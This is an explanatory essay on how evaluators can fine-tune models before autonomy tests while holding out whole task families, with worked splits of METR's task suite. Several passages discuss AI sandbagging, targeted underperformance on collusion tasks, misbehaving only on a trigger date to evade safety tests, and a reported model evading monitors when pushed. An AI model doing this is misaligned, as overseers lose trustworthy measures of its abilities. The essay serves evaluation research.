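# Holding out task families when fine-tuning on small autonomy evaluation suites

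## Why evaluators fine-tune before testing autonomy, and why they seldom do

An autonomy evaluation tests whether an AI system can complete substantial work without a person steering each step. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers use these evaluations to judge how much harm a model could do if it acted alone, or if someone set it to a harmful purpose. Before the test, an evaluator may train the model further on similar work, so that the score reflects what the model can do and not only how it behaves as shipped. But collections of autonomy tasks are small and many of the tasks are alike, so the model can end up learning the test. One remedy is to keep whole groups of related tasks out of the training and score the model only on those.

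METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, released an example protocol in 2024. In one of its tasks, the model must find likely duplicates in a set of payment records, using historical currency rates and handling every time-zone edge case correctly. METR estimates that this kind of work takes a person 16 to 64 hours. A language model only produces text, so to attempt the task it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold passes on the instructions, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, and a set of tasks like this one is called an autonomy suite.

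METR's list also has a task in which the agent must deduplicate a large dataset by fuzzy matching, which means finding records that are nearly but not exactly alike. An engineer who had just done that task would have a head start on the payment records. The two could reasonably count as one task family, which is a group of tasks that share a design, environment, code or solution method, so that solving one helps with the others.

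Capability elicitation is work done on a trained model so that its test score reflects what it can do. Improving the prompts or tools takes less effort than fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects example solutions and adjusts the weights to make each step in them more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a person grades them, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example solutions, but it can't improve a model that fails every attempt and gets no partial credit.

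Suppose an evaluator has 36 tasks in 12 families of three and no budget for writing more, so the training and test tasks must both come from those 36. If the evaluator shuffles them, trains on 24 and tests on the other 12, the chance that the other two tasks in a given test task's family also land in the test set is 11/35 × 10/34, or about 9 percent. Roughly eleven of the twelve test tasks will therefore have a task from the same family in the training set. If the score then rises, nobody can tell whether the model became a better agent, dropped a bad habit, or learned to solve these particular kinds of puzzle. Splitting by family avoids this overlap. The evaluator might train on six families, use two more to choose settings and decide when to stop, and hold out four for the final score. But then training covers only half the variety in the suite, and the final score comes from only four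 families.

### What a fine-tuned score is for

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) aims to score what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all that work first. The most direct reason is that somebody else may do it. A developer may publish the weights, a thief may steal them, or an employee may modify the model. Even if the weights are secure, many users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what they will find. METR also considers that an outside evaluator may fear the developer has altered the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of its underlying ability, which active elicitation makes harder to do.

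Much of the work is removing failures that have little to do with ability. METR calls these failures spurious, such as when the model refuses on ethical grounds, hands half the job back to an imagined human colleague, or submits an answer without checking it despite having most of its budget left. A small amount of training can fix such habits, and the fix should carry over to nearly any other set of tasks. Failures with no obvious fix, such as bad reasoning about a tricky technical concept, count as real limits unless the evaluator first removes them on practice tasks. METR considers that an evaluator has done enough if another team could not quickly and predictably improve the score. It described its recommendations as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

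"What the model could do" can mean two things. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, distinguishes two purposes that rely on much the same techniques. It treats a capability evaluation as a way to produce an upper bound on the model's dangerous performance in a given deployment.

Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could get out of the model by modifying it or building tools around it. The evaluator's team stands in for the attacker, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable. Redwood's example is a team of a hundred full-time contractors, which would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled. No team can match what the whole research community will do over the coming years, so the evaluator has to repeat the exercise as methods improve, which works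 only while the weights stay secure. The evaluator may train on any data the attacker could collect. Teaching the model new skills doesn't undermine the bound, since the attacker would be glad to teach them too and might train on the target task itself.

Generalization-bounding elicitation sets a limit on what the model might do unaided if something in its deployment inputs unlocks an ability that stayed hidden during the test. The ability may have stayed hidden because the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), is averse to harmful tasks, or imitates what a typical human would manage. This kind of elicitation places much stricter demands on the training data. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it must also be likely to hold back on the training tasks. Otherwise, the behaviour that training is supposed to remove never occurs during training. The training signal must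 also penalise holding back, which it cannot do if the graders cannot recognise the model's best work.

Redwood gives an example of how a small suite can fail to meet the first of those conditions. A developer collects ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. The model does badly on a test task that measures collusion between AI systems. The developer cannot conclude that the model is unable to collude, because collusion is strategically important and the model may be sandbagging on that task alone. A random split of thousands of tasks would put some collusion tasks in the training set, but a split of ten may not. METR concedes that its own protocol has much the same gap, since elicitation on other tasks would not fix a model that a developer had trained to fail the test tasks in particular.

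Moving the training tasks closer to the test tasks creates the opposite error. In one of Redwood's examples, a model must evade safety testing by misbehaving only when it sees a 2024 date. Direct training would teach this to almost any model, probably even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, so success afterwards would not be evidence that the model could do it before. An evaluator who wants this kind of bound therefore needs training tasks similar enough to the test tasks to expose the same reluctance but different enough not to teach the skill, and there is no general rule for how similar they should be.

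When Redwood published the essay, it doubted that models were capable of targeted sandbagging. If a developer could justify that doubt, prompting a "helpful-only" model (a version trained to comply with any request) would probably be enough, without fine-tuning on the specific ability. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with the model, says that Astra could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing when OpenAI pushed it to evade them. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this unprompted, but evaluators can no longer justify skipping fine-tuning by claiming that models cannot sandbag.

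### How much post-training added in METR's 2024 study

In 2024 METR tried to measure how much elicitation improves agents' performance. It tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. METR assembled 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, none of which it had used to develop its agents. Question answering and reasoning made up about three-fifths of the weight. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (word fragments read or written) per task, enough for performance to level off.

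With a simple scaffold that offered only a command line and Python, GPT-4 succeeded on 5 ± 2 percent of the tasks before post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 succeeded on 30 ± 6 percent with the same scaffold. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

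METR then added its own improvements. It switched to OpenAI's built-in format for calling tools and supplied extra tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the agent generated eight candidate actions at every step and took the one scored highest by a reward model, which was a second copy of the model trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together these changes raised success from 30 to 38 percent, again give or take 6, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should make sure a model has basic training in instruction following and agency before they test it, and that large further gains on a competently trained model do not seem easy to get.

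The evidence for the second lesson is weaker than it looks. METR fine-tuned the model that rated actions but left the model that produced them as OpenAI had made it. METR says fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations is an obvious technique that it did not use. The study therefore compares an untrained agent with a trained one, then the trained agent with the same agent in better scaffolding. It does not measure what an evaluator gains by training the agent itself on tasks like those in the suite, which is the gain that matters when holding out task families. The evidence for the first lesson is also limited, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more effort would have narrowed the gap. METR also included some task families only after checking that a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeeded at least occasionally, which may exaggerate differences between agents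 of about that ability.

Later results are less directly about autonomy. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. That range is for elicitation techniques in general. OpenAI's 2026 biology results suggest that the gain from elicitation depends heavily on what is holding a particular model back. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, and 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, a helpful-only version scored slightly lower than the standard one, 0.35 against 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Removing refusals helps a great deal when refusals are the obstacle, but a model that fails to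 debug a training run has usually not refused to, so the corresponding step for such tasks would be training on similar ones.

### What developers report doing

At least one developer has committed in writing to such training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published risk policies, quotes the developer's commitment to fine-tune a model on the capability being evaluated, with resources matched to those of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers gave the commitment 75 percent for thoroughness and wanted more specifics, such as how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

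Evaluators still seldom fine-tune models before testing them. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that public reports gave limited evidence that it had followed through. A commenter on the post, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning colleagues that it would be worse than useless without fine-tuning. Everyone had agreed that fine-tuning would come eventually, but almost three years later the commenter was sad to see that it still was not the norm.

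OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra fits that pattern. It lists scaffolding and prompting among the methods OpenAI tried, calls the results a lower bound, and names fine-tuning among the things that could bring out more capability. OpenAI concluded that Astra fell short of its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Of the three risk areas OpenAI formally tracked under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), self-improvement is the closest to autonomy. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication were in a lower tier of research topics for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. In November 2026, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became OpenAI's first released model to meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This does not show that the September verdict was wrong, because the successor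 is a different model. But elicitation matters most when a model is judged to be below the threshold, because a better-elicited score could overturn that verdict.

Anthropic has moved away from task scores for this purpose. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model does not pose the risk Anthropic associates with automated research and development, and gives two grounds: Anthropic sees no sustained doubling of its own pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and the model is not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Fine-tuning on a task suite would have no direct bearing on either. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a drift from formal tests to "largely vibe checks", and attributes this to models that keep reaching the top of the formal tests. Elicitation can raise a score very little when the model is already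 near the maximum.

Both companies do prepare special versions of their models for biology. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for expert red teaming and for the automated tests where refusals would otherwise lower the score. OpenAI reported helpful-only results for its most sensitive biology tests and gave a helpful-only version to SecureBio, an outside nonprofit. The contrast with autonomy is therefore real but limited, because training a model to stop refusing is different from training it on the tested skill. OpenAI did train on the tested skill in biology and cybersecurity for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in 2025, but this is far from routine even in those fields.

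### Why training on autonomy tasks is rare

The most obvious obstacle is the shortage of tasks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives test sizes in three areas, and a selection shows how they differ.

| Area | Test | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions |
| Biology | TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitGym | 869 challenges |
| Cybersecurity | SRE-Bench | 262 program files, from 19 programs |
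| AI self-improvement | Internal research debugging | 41 bugs |
| AI self-improvement | PostTrainBench Lite | 12 tasks |
| AI self-improvement | MLE-Bench Revised | 72 competition problems |

PostTrainBench has twelve tasks, but by any sensible sorting they make one family. In each, the agent has five hours and one high-end graphics processor to improve a small language model, and the twelve tasks are all the pairings of three such models with four benchmarks. Other suites also shrink when their tasks are grouped. SRE-Bench goes from 262 items to 19 once an evaluator groups the files by the program they came from, and cybersecurity has small suites as well. METR's protocol has only one or two tasks in its two longest categories. METR's *autonomy evals guide* says that the organisation would like more tasks and harder ones, and that evaluators will probably want to write extra tasks to train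 on. The shortage of tasks is a real obstacle, but money and labour can reduce it, and an evaluator who writes new training families need not take them from the test set.

Cost is harder to judge, because it depends on the method. METR advises giving an agent a computing budget of at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. At a wage of $100 an hour, that is at least $6,400 for one attempt at a 32-hour task. Reinforcement learning repeats each task many times, and a hundred attempts at this one could cost $640,000, when METR wants the entire evaluation to fit into a month and a few million dollars. A hundred attempts at a half-hour task could cost $10,000. Supervised fine-tuning avoids most of the expense, because the model learns from finished solutions instead of making its own attempts. So cost explains why an outside evaluator would not run reinforcement learning on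 week-long tasks. It does not explain much about why frontier developers seldom fine-tune before testing, since their ordinary training runs are far more expensive, or why evaluators seldom train on short tasks, if what the model learns there carries over to long ones.

Supervised fine-tuning requires finished solutions, which often don't exist for autonomy tasks. This is partly deliberate, because METR tried to design tasks with no solution on the public web so that models could not have memorised one. Solutions also take a long time to produce. A biology question comes with a short written answer, whereas a solution to a 32-hour engineering task is a record of 32 hours of somebody's work. Evaluators could instead use ratings of single actions, like those METR collected for its reward model, which take less work to produce than whole solutions, or reinforcement learning, which requires only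 a scorer. Even if expert solutions were available, a model trained to copy them could lose a strategy that suits it better. Redwood points to agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, which checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

Limited access to weights is a good explanation for why outside evaluators seldom fine-tune, but it doesn't explain why developers seldom do. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which offered only supervised training and probably adjusted just a small part of the model. METR thought that full access might have given substantially stronger results. Time can also be short. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI examined how well the model's reasoning could be monitored, but did not manage to complete the tests that involved agents.

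The last and strongest argument against fine-tuning is that today's models have already had so much training as agents that an evaluator's fine-tuning would add little. In 2024, METR could assume that a model arrived as a chat assistant, poorly equipped for long independent work. In 2026, OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to attack a web browser with almost no human guidance, and the model had a working exploit after 29 hours. Such a model no longer lacks training in basic agency. However, the published measurement behind the argument is still METR's 8-point gain, which comes from a study that never trained the acting model, and OpenAI itself does not claim that fine-tuning would add nothing.

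How far the argument applies also depends on which bound the evaluator wants. An attacker who steals a well-trained agent has less to gain from generic agent training, which is reassuring for a human-bounding evaluation, although the attacker could still specialise the model. The developer's training is much less reassuring about deliberate underperformance. According to Redwood, ordinary training tends to remove a bad habit that shows up across many tasks, because the habit keeps coming up during training. A model that held back only on a few strategically important tasks could still do so after any amount of general agent training.

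## Sorting tasks into families and drawing the split

Before fine-tuning, an evaluator has to decide which tasks are related. This takes more reading than computing. The evaluator records the main features of every task, groups tasks that have too much in common, and assigns each whole group to training, development or the final test.

### Deciding which tasks belong together

Six features account for most of the ways in which practice on one task can help with another.

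| Feature | What to record | How much a match counts |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The machine, services, tools and data the agent works with | Little for an ordinary Linux container, more for an unusual system the agent must learn |
| Starter code | Programs or files the agent begins with | Enough on its own, if understanding the code is part of the work |
| Grader | The script, rubric or person that sets the score | Partial, and more under reinforcement learning, where the grader supplies the reward |
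| Source | The benchmark, competition or template behind the task | Partial |
| Domain | The subject, such as cybersecurity or data analysis | Never enough, but useful for balancing the split later |
| Solution method | The main steps of a good solution | Enough on its own |

A workable rule is to put two tasks in the same family if they share starter code or a solution method, or if they share any two of an unusual environment, a grader and a source. Under this rule, two hacking tasks in ordinary Linux containers belong to separate families if they come from different competitions and have different flaws to find. Two tasks about the same undocumented web service, graded by the same script, belong to the same family even if one asks for a bug fix and the other for a report.

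The solution method is the hardest of the six to judge. One approach is to estimate how much time a person would save on one task just after finishing the other, and to group the two if the saving exceeds, say, a quarter. For example, someone who had finished METR's fuzzy-matching task could reuse much of the matching code in the longer, 32-hour payment-records task, but would still have to handle currency rates and time zones. A saving of six hours would put the pair just under the limit, and a saving of ten would put it over. Competent engineers could disagree about which estimate is right, and the limit is arbitrary, so the evaluator should write it down before seeing any scores.

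Human time savings are also an imperfect guide to what a model gains, because a model can benefit from things that save a person no time, such as learning that the grader reads only one output file. The list therefore includes the grader and the environment, even though an engineer would hardly think of them as part of the problem.

Comparing every pair of tasks takes too long in all but the smallest suites, since 36 tasks make 630 pairs and 195 tasks make 18,915. It is quicker to sort the list by each feature in turn and compare solution methods only for tasks that end up next to each other or have similar descriptions. Two people can do this separately and then discuss the pairs they disagree on.

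If they still disagree, the safer choice depends on what the score is for. Separating two related tasks puts something close to a test task into the training set and inflates the held-out gain, so an evaluator who wants to show that an improvement transferred should join doubtful pairs. An evaluator who only wants to bound what an attacker could achieve has less reason to join them, because joining unrelated tasks leaves fewer families and may withhold useful practice, which could make the final score too low.

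Links can also form chains. Suppose the fuzzy-matching task shares a method with the payments task, and shares a customer database and its code with a task about speeding up slow queries. The payments and slow-query tasks have almost nothing in common, but putting them on opposite sides of the split would separate the fuzzy-matching task from one of them, so all three have to stay together. In a small suite, a few such chains can include half the tasks. It is then often better to drop the middle task from a chain, which leaves two usable families.

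### Why the author's labels are not enough

A suite's tasks usually come already grouped, and the group labels are a good place to start. But the tasks were grouped to make them easier to write, run or describe, which may have little to do with what a model could carry over from one to another.

In METR's 2024 post-training study, the `clone_game` and `clone_voice` families have little in common except a word in their names. In `clone_game`, the agent explores a small web service that runs a game and builds a copy of it. In `clone_voice`, it uses a commercial speech service to imitate somebody's voice. By contrast, `clone_game` and `make_web_server` look unrelated by name, but both end with the agent writing a simple web service, though it is given the specification in `make_web_server` and has to discover it in `clone_game`. An evaluator could defend either joining these two families or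 keeping them separate, and the worked example below joins them.

A label can also be too broad. The study's `gaia` family has 49 questions from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, and they may have little to do with each other. Their shared source, answer format and style are still reasons to keep them on the same side of the split. But practice on one question will probably help less with the next than it would in a family built around one program.

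Even the meaning of "family" varies. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting evaluation results, uses "family" to mean a group of related benchmarks, such as all the versions of the programming test SWE-bench, and "split" to mean a subject within a benchmark, such as algebra within a mathematics test. Someone who reads that a developer "held out a family" needs to find out whether that was three tasks or several whole benchmarks.

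Researchers faced a similar problem long before agents existed. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, lists dependence between the training and test parts as a recurring concern and reports that random splits can give optimistic estimates. One remedy it lists is to split by query. In work on turning questions into database commands, this means keeping all questions with the same underlying command on the same side of the split, however they are worded. Grouping agent tasks by solution method applies the same idea.

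### What each level of holding out supports

Once the families are fixed, the evaluator can choose how different the test tasks should be from the training tasks. A greater difference supports a broader claim.

| What is new in the test | What a gain supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of a training task, with other names, numbers or files | The model did more than memorise an answer | It memorised the procedure |
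| A new task in a training family | The model can apply the family's methods to a fresh problem | Training taught this kind of task and nothing wider |
| A new family in a known domain | The improvement reaches tasks of a different design | The model picked up knowledge of the domain |
| A new domain | The improvement does not depend on knowledge of one subject | The model learned the suite's tools, instructions or graders |
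| A new suite by other authors | The improvement survives a change of tools and graders | The suites overlap in content |

A gain on new tasks from a training family is still a held-in gain, and it counts as held-out only when the tasks come from a new family. For autonomy, a new family is the lowest level worth calling transfer, because the work that worries an evaluator will rarely come from the training families. The levels don't nest perfectly, since a new suite may well include a task that resembles a training task, so the evaluator has to apply the family test across suites too.

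Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, tested a small model at several of these levels. They used reinforcement learning to train the four-billion-parameter model to finish computer tasks without using more access than each task required. For example, deleting files would count as a failure if the task only required reading them. The model practised on 1,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

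For the test, they wrote 300 new tasks within the training families, changing the vocabulary, content, answer fields and templates. Another 200 came from families left out of training, including transformations of logs and data, and message formats new to the model. An attempt was a safe success only if the agent completed the task, gathered the necessary evidence, left the system in the right state and stayed within its authority. They also ran three benchmarks by other authors. The within-family figures below were calculated by subtraction from their published totals.

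| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks in training families | Safe success | 62.6% | 97.7% |
| 200 tasks in excluded families | Safe success | 67.5% | 100% |
| MetaTool | Correct answers about tool use | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| FORTIS, second task | Choices with too much access (lower is better) | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| ToolPrivBench | Scenarios with too much access (lower is better) | 45.2% | 45.0% |

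The model gained 35 points on held-in families and 32 on excluded families. The 32-point gain was the largest possible, since the model ended with no failures in 1,020 attempts. These results appear to show nearly complete transfer, but on the outside benchmarks the model improved by only two or three points, or not at all. The gains are not strictly comparable because the measures differ, but the drop is large enough to need an explanation.

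The most likely explanation is that the excluded families were fairly close to the training families. All 2,000 tasks ran in the same sandbox, with the same program checking the agent's actions and the same kind of automatic verifier. Applied strictly, the rule above would put them all in one family, because they share an unusual environment and a grading system. Tu and Tu similarly suggest that the ToolPrivBench result may mean the learned behaviour works well under the familiar interface's rules but needs explicit instruction elsewhere. When they added an instruction about privileges, the rate of excessive access on ToolPrivBench fell by 7 points for the trained model and by 4 for the original. Their excluded families support a claim about new kinds of task within one environment, which is useful but narrower than "new families" suggests.

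The way Tu and Tu chose their model also inflates the result. They trained three copies that differed only in their random starting conditions and kept the one that did best on 206 of the same 500 test tasks, so those 206 also served as development tasks. The chosen copy scored 97.6 percent on them and the other two about 86. Averaged over all three, the gain on that subset is 28 points instead of 36. The two weaker copies also produced malformed commands in some of the excluded families, so the perfect score on excluded families comes from the copy that avoided a problem the held-out tasks exposed.

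In a follow-up to the disappointing result on ToolPrivBench, the researchers trained the chosen model on 400 more tasks, half written in the style of that benchmark and half repeated from the original set. The rate of excessive access on ToolPrivBench then fell from 45 to 38 percent. They describe this as evidence of generalisation, and they did check the new tasks for direct copying. But because half the tasks imitated the benchmark, it no longer counts as a new suite in the sense of the table, and the improvement is closer to a held-in gain.

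### Dividing 195 tasks in 12 families

The task list from METR's 2024 study provides a real example. The last column gives one possible split, though METR never proposed splitting the suite for fine-tuning.

| METR's label | Tasks | What the agent does | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpqa_diamond` | 50 | Answers hard science questions, with web access | Training |
| `gaia` | 49 | Answers questions from an AI-assistant benchmark | Training |
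| `fermi_estimate` | 38 | Makes rough numerical estimates without internet access | Final test |
| `sadservers` | 17 | Repairs faults on a server | Final test |
| `blackbox_optimize` | 14 | Finds inputs that maximise an unknown function | Development |
| `advent_of_code` | 9 | Solves short programming puzzles | Training |
| `make_web_server` | 6 | Builds a web service to a specification | Training |
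| `avoid_shutdown` | 4 | Keeps a process running while another program tries to stop it | Final test |
| `clone_game` | 3 | Copies a game that runs as a web service | Training |
| `clone_voice` | 2 | Produces a voice clip with a speech service | Development |
| `hackthebox` | 2 | Solves very easy hacking challenges | Final test |
| `machine_learning` | 1 | Adapts an image classifier to photographs of food | Development |

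The three question-answering families at the top hold 137 of the 195 tasks. Suppose a program assigns each task to training with a probability of 70 percent, regardless of family. The chance that all 17 server repairs end up on the same side of the split is 0.7^17 + 0.3^17, or about 0.2 percent. Only the very small families have a substantial chance of staying together. On average, 58.5 tasks go to the test set, and fewer than one of them comes from a family that is absent from training.

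Joining the two web-service families leaves 11 families. The server repairs and the shutdown task are a borderline pair, because both involve managing processes on a computer but have different goals and obstacles. Putting such a pair on the same side of the split without merging it has little downside, and the same is true of the two question sets that the agent can answer by browsing. Before drawing the split, the evaluator also sets conditions for balance. Here, each part should contain some coding and some reasoning, and the final test should get one of the three largest families.

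The parts should also be similar in difficulty. Human completion times are a convenient measure because they don't require running the model on the test tasks. METR's protocol lists Fermi estimates and quick research questions at 4 to 15 minutes, and server repairs and building a small local server at 15 to 60 minutes. Both the training and test parts have tasks from each of these ranges. Several divisions will usually satisfy the conditions, and the evaluator should choose among them at random so that nobody can pick the families on which the model is expected to do well.

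The division in the table gives 117 tasks to training, 17 to development and 61 to the final test. It also shows how much a suite like this gives up:

- The only machine-learning task is in development, so the final score cannot say anything about AI research. The only hacking family is in the final test, where it works as a new domain, but with two very easy tasks.
- Question answering makes up 99 of the 117 training tasks. That is poor practice for long independent work.
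- Fermi estimates make up 62 percent of the final test if every task counts equally.

An evaluator can partly fix the imbalance within each part. Training could use 15 questions from each of the two large benchmarks instead of 99 in total. For scoring, METR suggests that a family's total weight should grow with the logarithm of its number of tasks, which lowers the share of the Fermi estimates to 43 percent. Equal weight for each family would lower it to 25 percent, but two easy hacking challenges would then count as much as 38 estimates. Because the logarithm of one is zero, the logarithmic formula would drop a family with a single task from the score, and adding one to each family's count prevents this.

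The shortage of families in some domains cannot be fixed. An evaluator who wants to train on cybersecurity tasks and test on an unseen cybersecurity family needs at least two such families, or three if the development set should also cover cybersecurity.

### Published advice on the size of each part

METR's protocol divides tasks by whether they are public. The evaluator uses public tasks for development, keeps private ones for the test, and writes extra tasks to train on. Keeping tasks private reduces the risk that the model saw them before the evaluation began. But if a family includes both public and private tasks, the evaluator will tune on a task from the same family as a test task, so the evaluator also has to check that no family is split between the two sets.

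A footnote in the protocol describes a more ambitious improvement that METR would like to make. The evaluator would choose training and development tasks that differ from each other about as much as the test suite differs from the real world. If the agent then gained 20 points on training tasks and 12 on development tasks, that would give a rough idea of how much of a test result to expect in real work. Nobody knows how much the test suite differs from the real world, but the idea is still a good argument against choosing development families that are nearly the same as the training families, since those would make every method look as if it generalised.

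In 2024, METR did not consider keeping test tasks secret an especially high priority, mainly because a developer who wanted a low score could skip agent training without knowing anything about the test. Skipping agent training is less plausible now, and an evaluator who fine-tunes the model has the opposite problem, a score that is too high to support the claim based on it.

More recent advice gives actual proportions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document from July 2026, comes from a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends three separate sets:

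- an exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things by hand;
- a tuning set with 70 to 80 percent of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20 to 30 percent, which nobody looks at until tuning is over.

The network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, because it is the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets that usually matters. The document formally excludes agentic evaluations from its scope but says that many of its practices apply to them. UK AISI says the network's next best practices will give particular attention to agentic capabilities.

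For an autonomy suite, the recommended 20 to 30 percent could mean a share of the tasks or a share of the families. With METR's list, that share of the tasks is 39 to 58. The 50 science questions would satisfy that on their own, but the final score would then come from a single family that has little to do with autonomy. Counting families avoids this, but three is the only number of families within the range, since two of the 12 are 17 percent, three are 25 percent and four are 33 percent. Those three could contain anywhere from five to 137 tasks, depending on which ones the evaluator draws, so the evaluator has to check the number of tasks as well as the number of families.

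Fine-tuning also requires separate development families. One tuning set is enough when an evaluator only adjusts prompts, but a fine-tuned model may do well on its training tasks because it has memorised them, so the evaluator needs other families to decide when to stop training. Twelve families might then be split into one for exploration, six for training, two for development and three for the final test. Because three is only a quarter of the total, some evaluators will prefer to move a fourth family from training to the final test.

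Whatever the proportions, readers can judge the split only if the evaluator describes it. Reuel and colleagues drew a reporting framework from 52 papers on evaluation practice. Under splits and holdouts, it covers the purpose of each part, how the evaluator built it across task types, difficulty, domain and source, and the rules for changing it afterwards. Across 635 benchmarks, the median documentation filled in only about 11 percent of the fields they checked. An autonomy evaluator could do much better by publishing the table of features, the links and the date the split became final. If the tasks must stay secret, readers can still learn a good deal from the number of tasks in each family and a one-line description, as in METR's table.

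The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, a project that seeks agreement on common practice by consulting people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. It uses the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. The advice above suggests why it is difficult to agree on splits. A fixed percentage is easy to follow and check, but it suits a benchmark with thousands of independent questions better than a suite with a dozen families. METR's distance between sets is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but it is much harder to specify.

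### Holding out each family in turn

With so few families, the result of a fixed split may depend on which families were held out. Rotation uses every family for both training and testing. The evaluator trains the original model on all families but one and tests it on the one left out. The evaluator then starts again from the original model and leaves out a different family, repeating this until each family has been held out once.

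Two families that might count as one should be held out together. METR's 11 families form nine blocks if the two browsing question sets are paired and the server repairs are paired with the shutdown task, so holding out each block in turn takes nine training runs. These runs use unequal amounts of training data, because leaving out the browsing questions removes 99 tasks and halves the training set, while leaving out the machine-learning task changes almost nothing. Capping the large families at about 15 tasks makes the runs more alike.

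One of the two main drawbacks of rotation is the amount of computing it takes. A single run by Tu and Tu involved 12,000 attempts, so nine runs would involve 108,000. That is feasible for their small model and short tasks, but hardly for reinforcement learning on tasks that take a person a week. Grouping the blocks into three or four larger ones reduces the number of runs to three or four.

The other drawback of rotation is that no family remains untouched. If the evaluator looks at the nine results, changes the learning rate and repeats the rotation, results from every family have influenced the settings. To avoid this, the evaluator must either fix the settings before the rotation starts or set aside some of the training families in each run for development. A cautious evaluator could also keep two families out of the rotation and use them once at the end.

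Each of the nine scores comes from a slightly different model, so the result describes the training method more than any one model. Together, the scores show how much the method adds on a family the model has not trained on, which is usually what an elicitation study needs to know. The scores are not fully independent, because any two runs share most of their training tasks. They still show whether the gain appears in most families or comes from one or two, which a fixed split with three test families can easily miss.

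## Choosing training tasks that are related but distinct

After splitting the task families, the evaluator has to decide what the model should practise on. Suppose one held-out family consists of repairing faulty servers, like the `sadservers` tasks in METR's list. Practising on other broken servers would probably raise the score, but partly by teaching the model the usual causes of server faults. Trivia questions would avoid that, but they might not correct the habits that hold the agent back, such as giving up after one failed command. Cleaning up data files from a command line would be a compromise, because it uses the same tools and takes similar patience, but the faults in the test would still be new to the model.

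Training on tasks too close to the evaluation can create the ability it is meant to reveal, as in Redwood's example of the 2024 date. If the tasks are too distant, training produces no gain, and the evaluator may conclude that there was nothing to elicit when the training had too little to do with the evaluation tasks. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that false reassurance is at least as bad as an inflated score.

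### Four sources of training tasks

| Source | Cost | Closeness to the held-out families | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other families in the suite | No new writing, but each one leaves a family fewer for the test | Same scaffold, often the same authors and graders | Too few tasks and too little variety |
| Public agent benchmarks | Low, because tasks and graders already exist | Differs from one benchmark to the next | The model may already know them, and some may resemble the suite |
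| Newly written tasks | High, especially for tasks that take a person days | The evaluator decides | Writers who know the held-out tasks may imitate them |
| Machine-generated environments | Low per task once the generator works | Easy to steer in either direction | Faulty graders, short tasks and repeated patterns |

Public and machine-generated tasks are now plentiful. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training environments for long agent tasks, describes how the supply grew. Researchers first collected real problems from software projects and the tests that check a fix. Later they created their own, for example by planting bugs in working programs. Language models now write entire terminal tasks, including the container and the grader. One of the larger collections, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), has about 490,000 samples. Nearly half are existing mathematics, coding and software-repair problems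 converted for use in a terminal, and the rest are newly generated.

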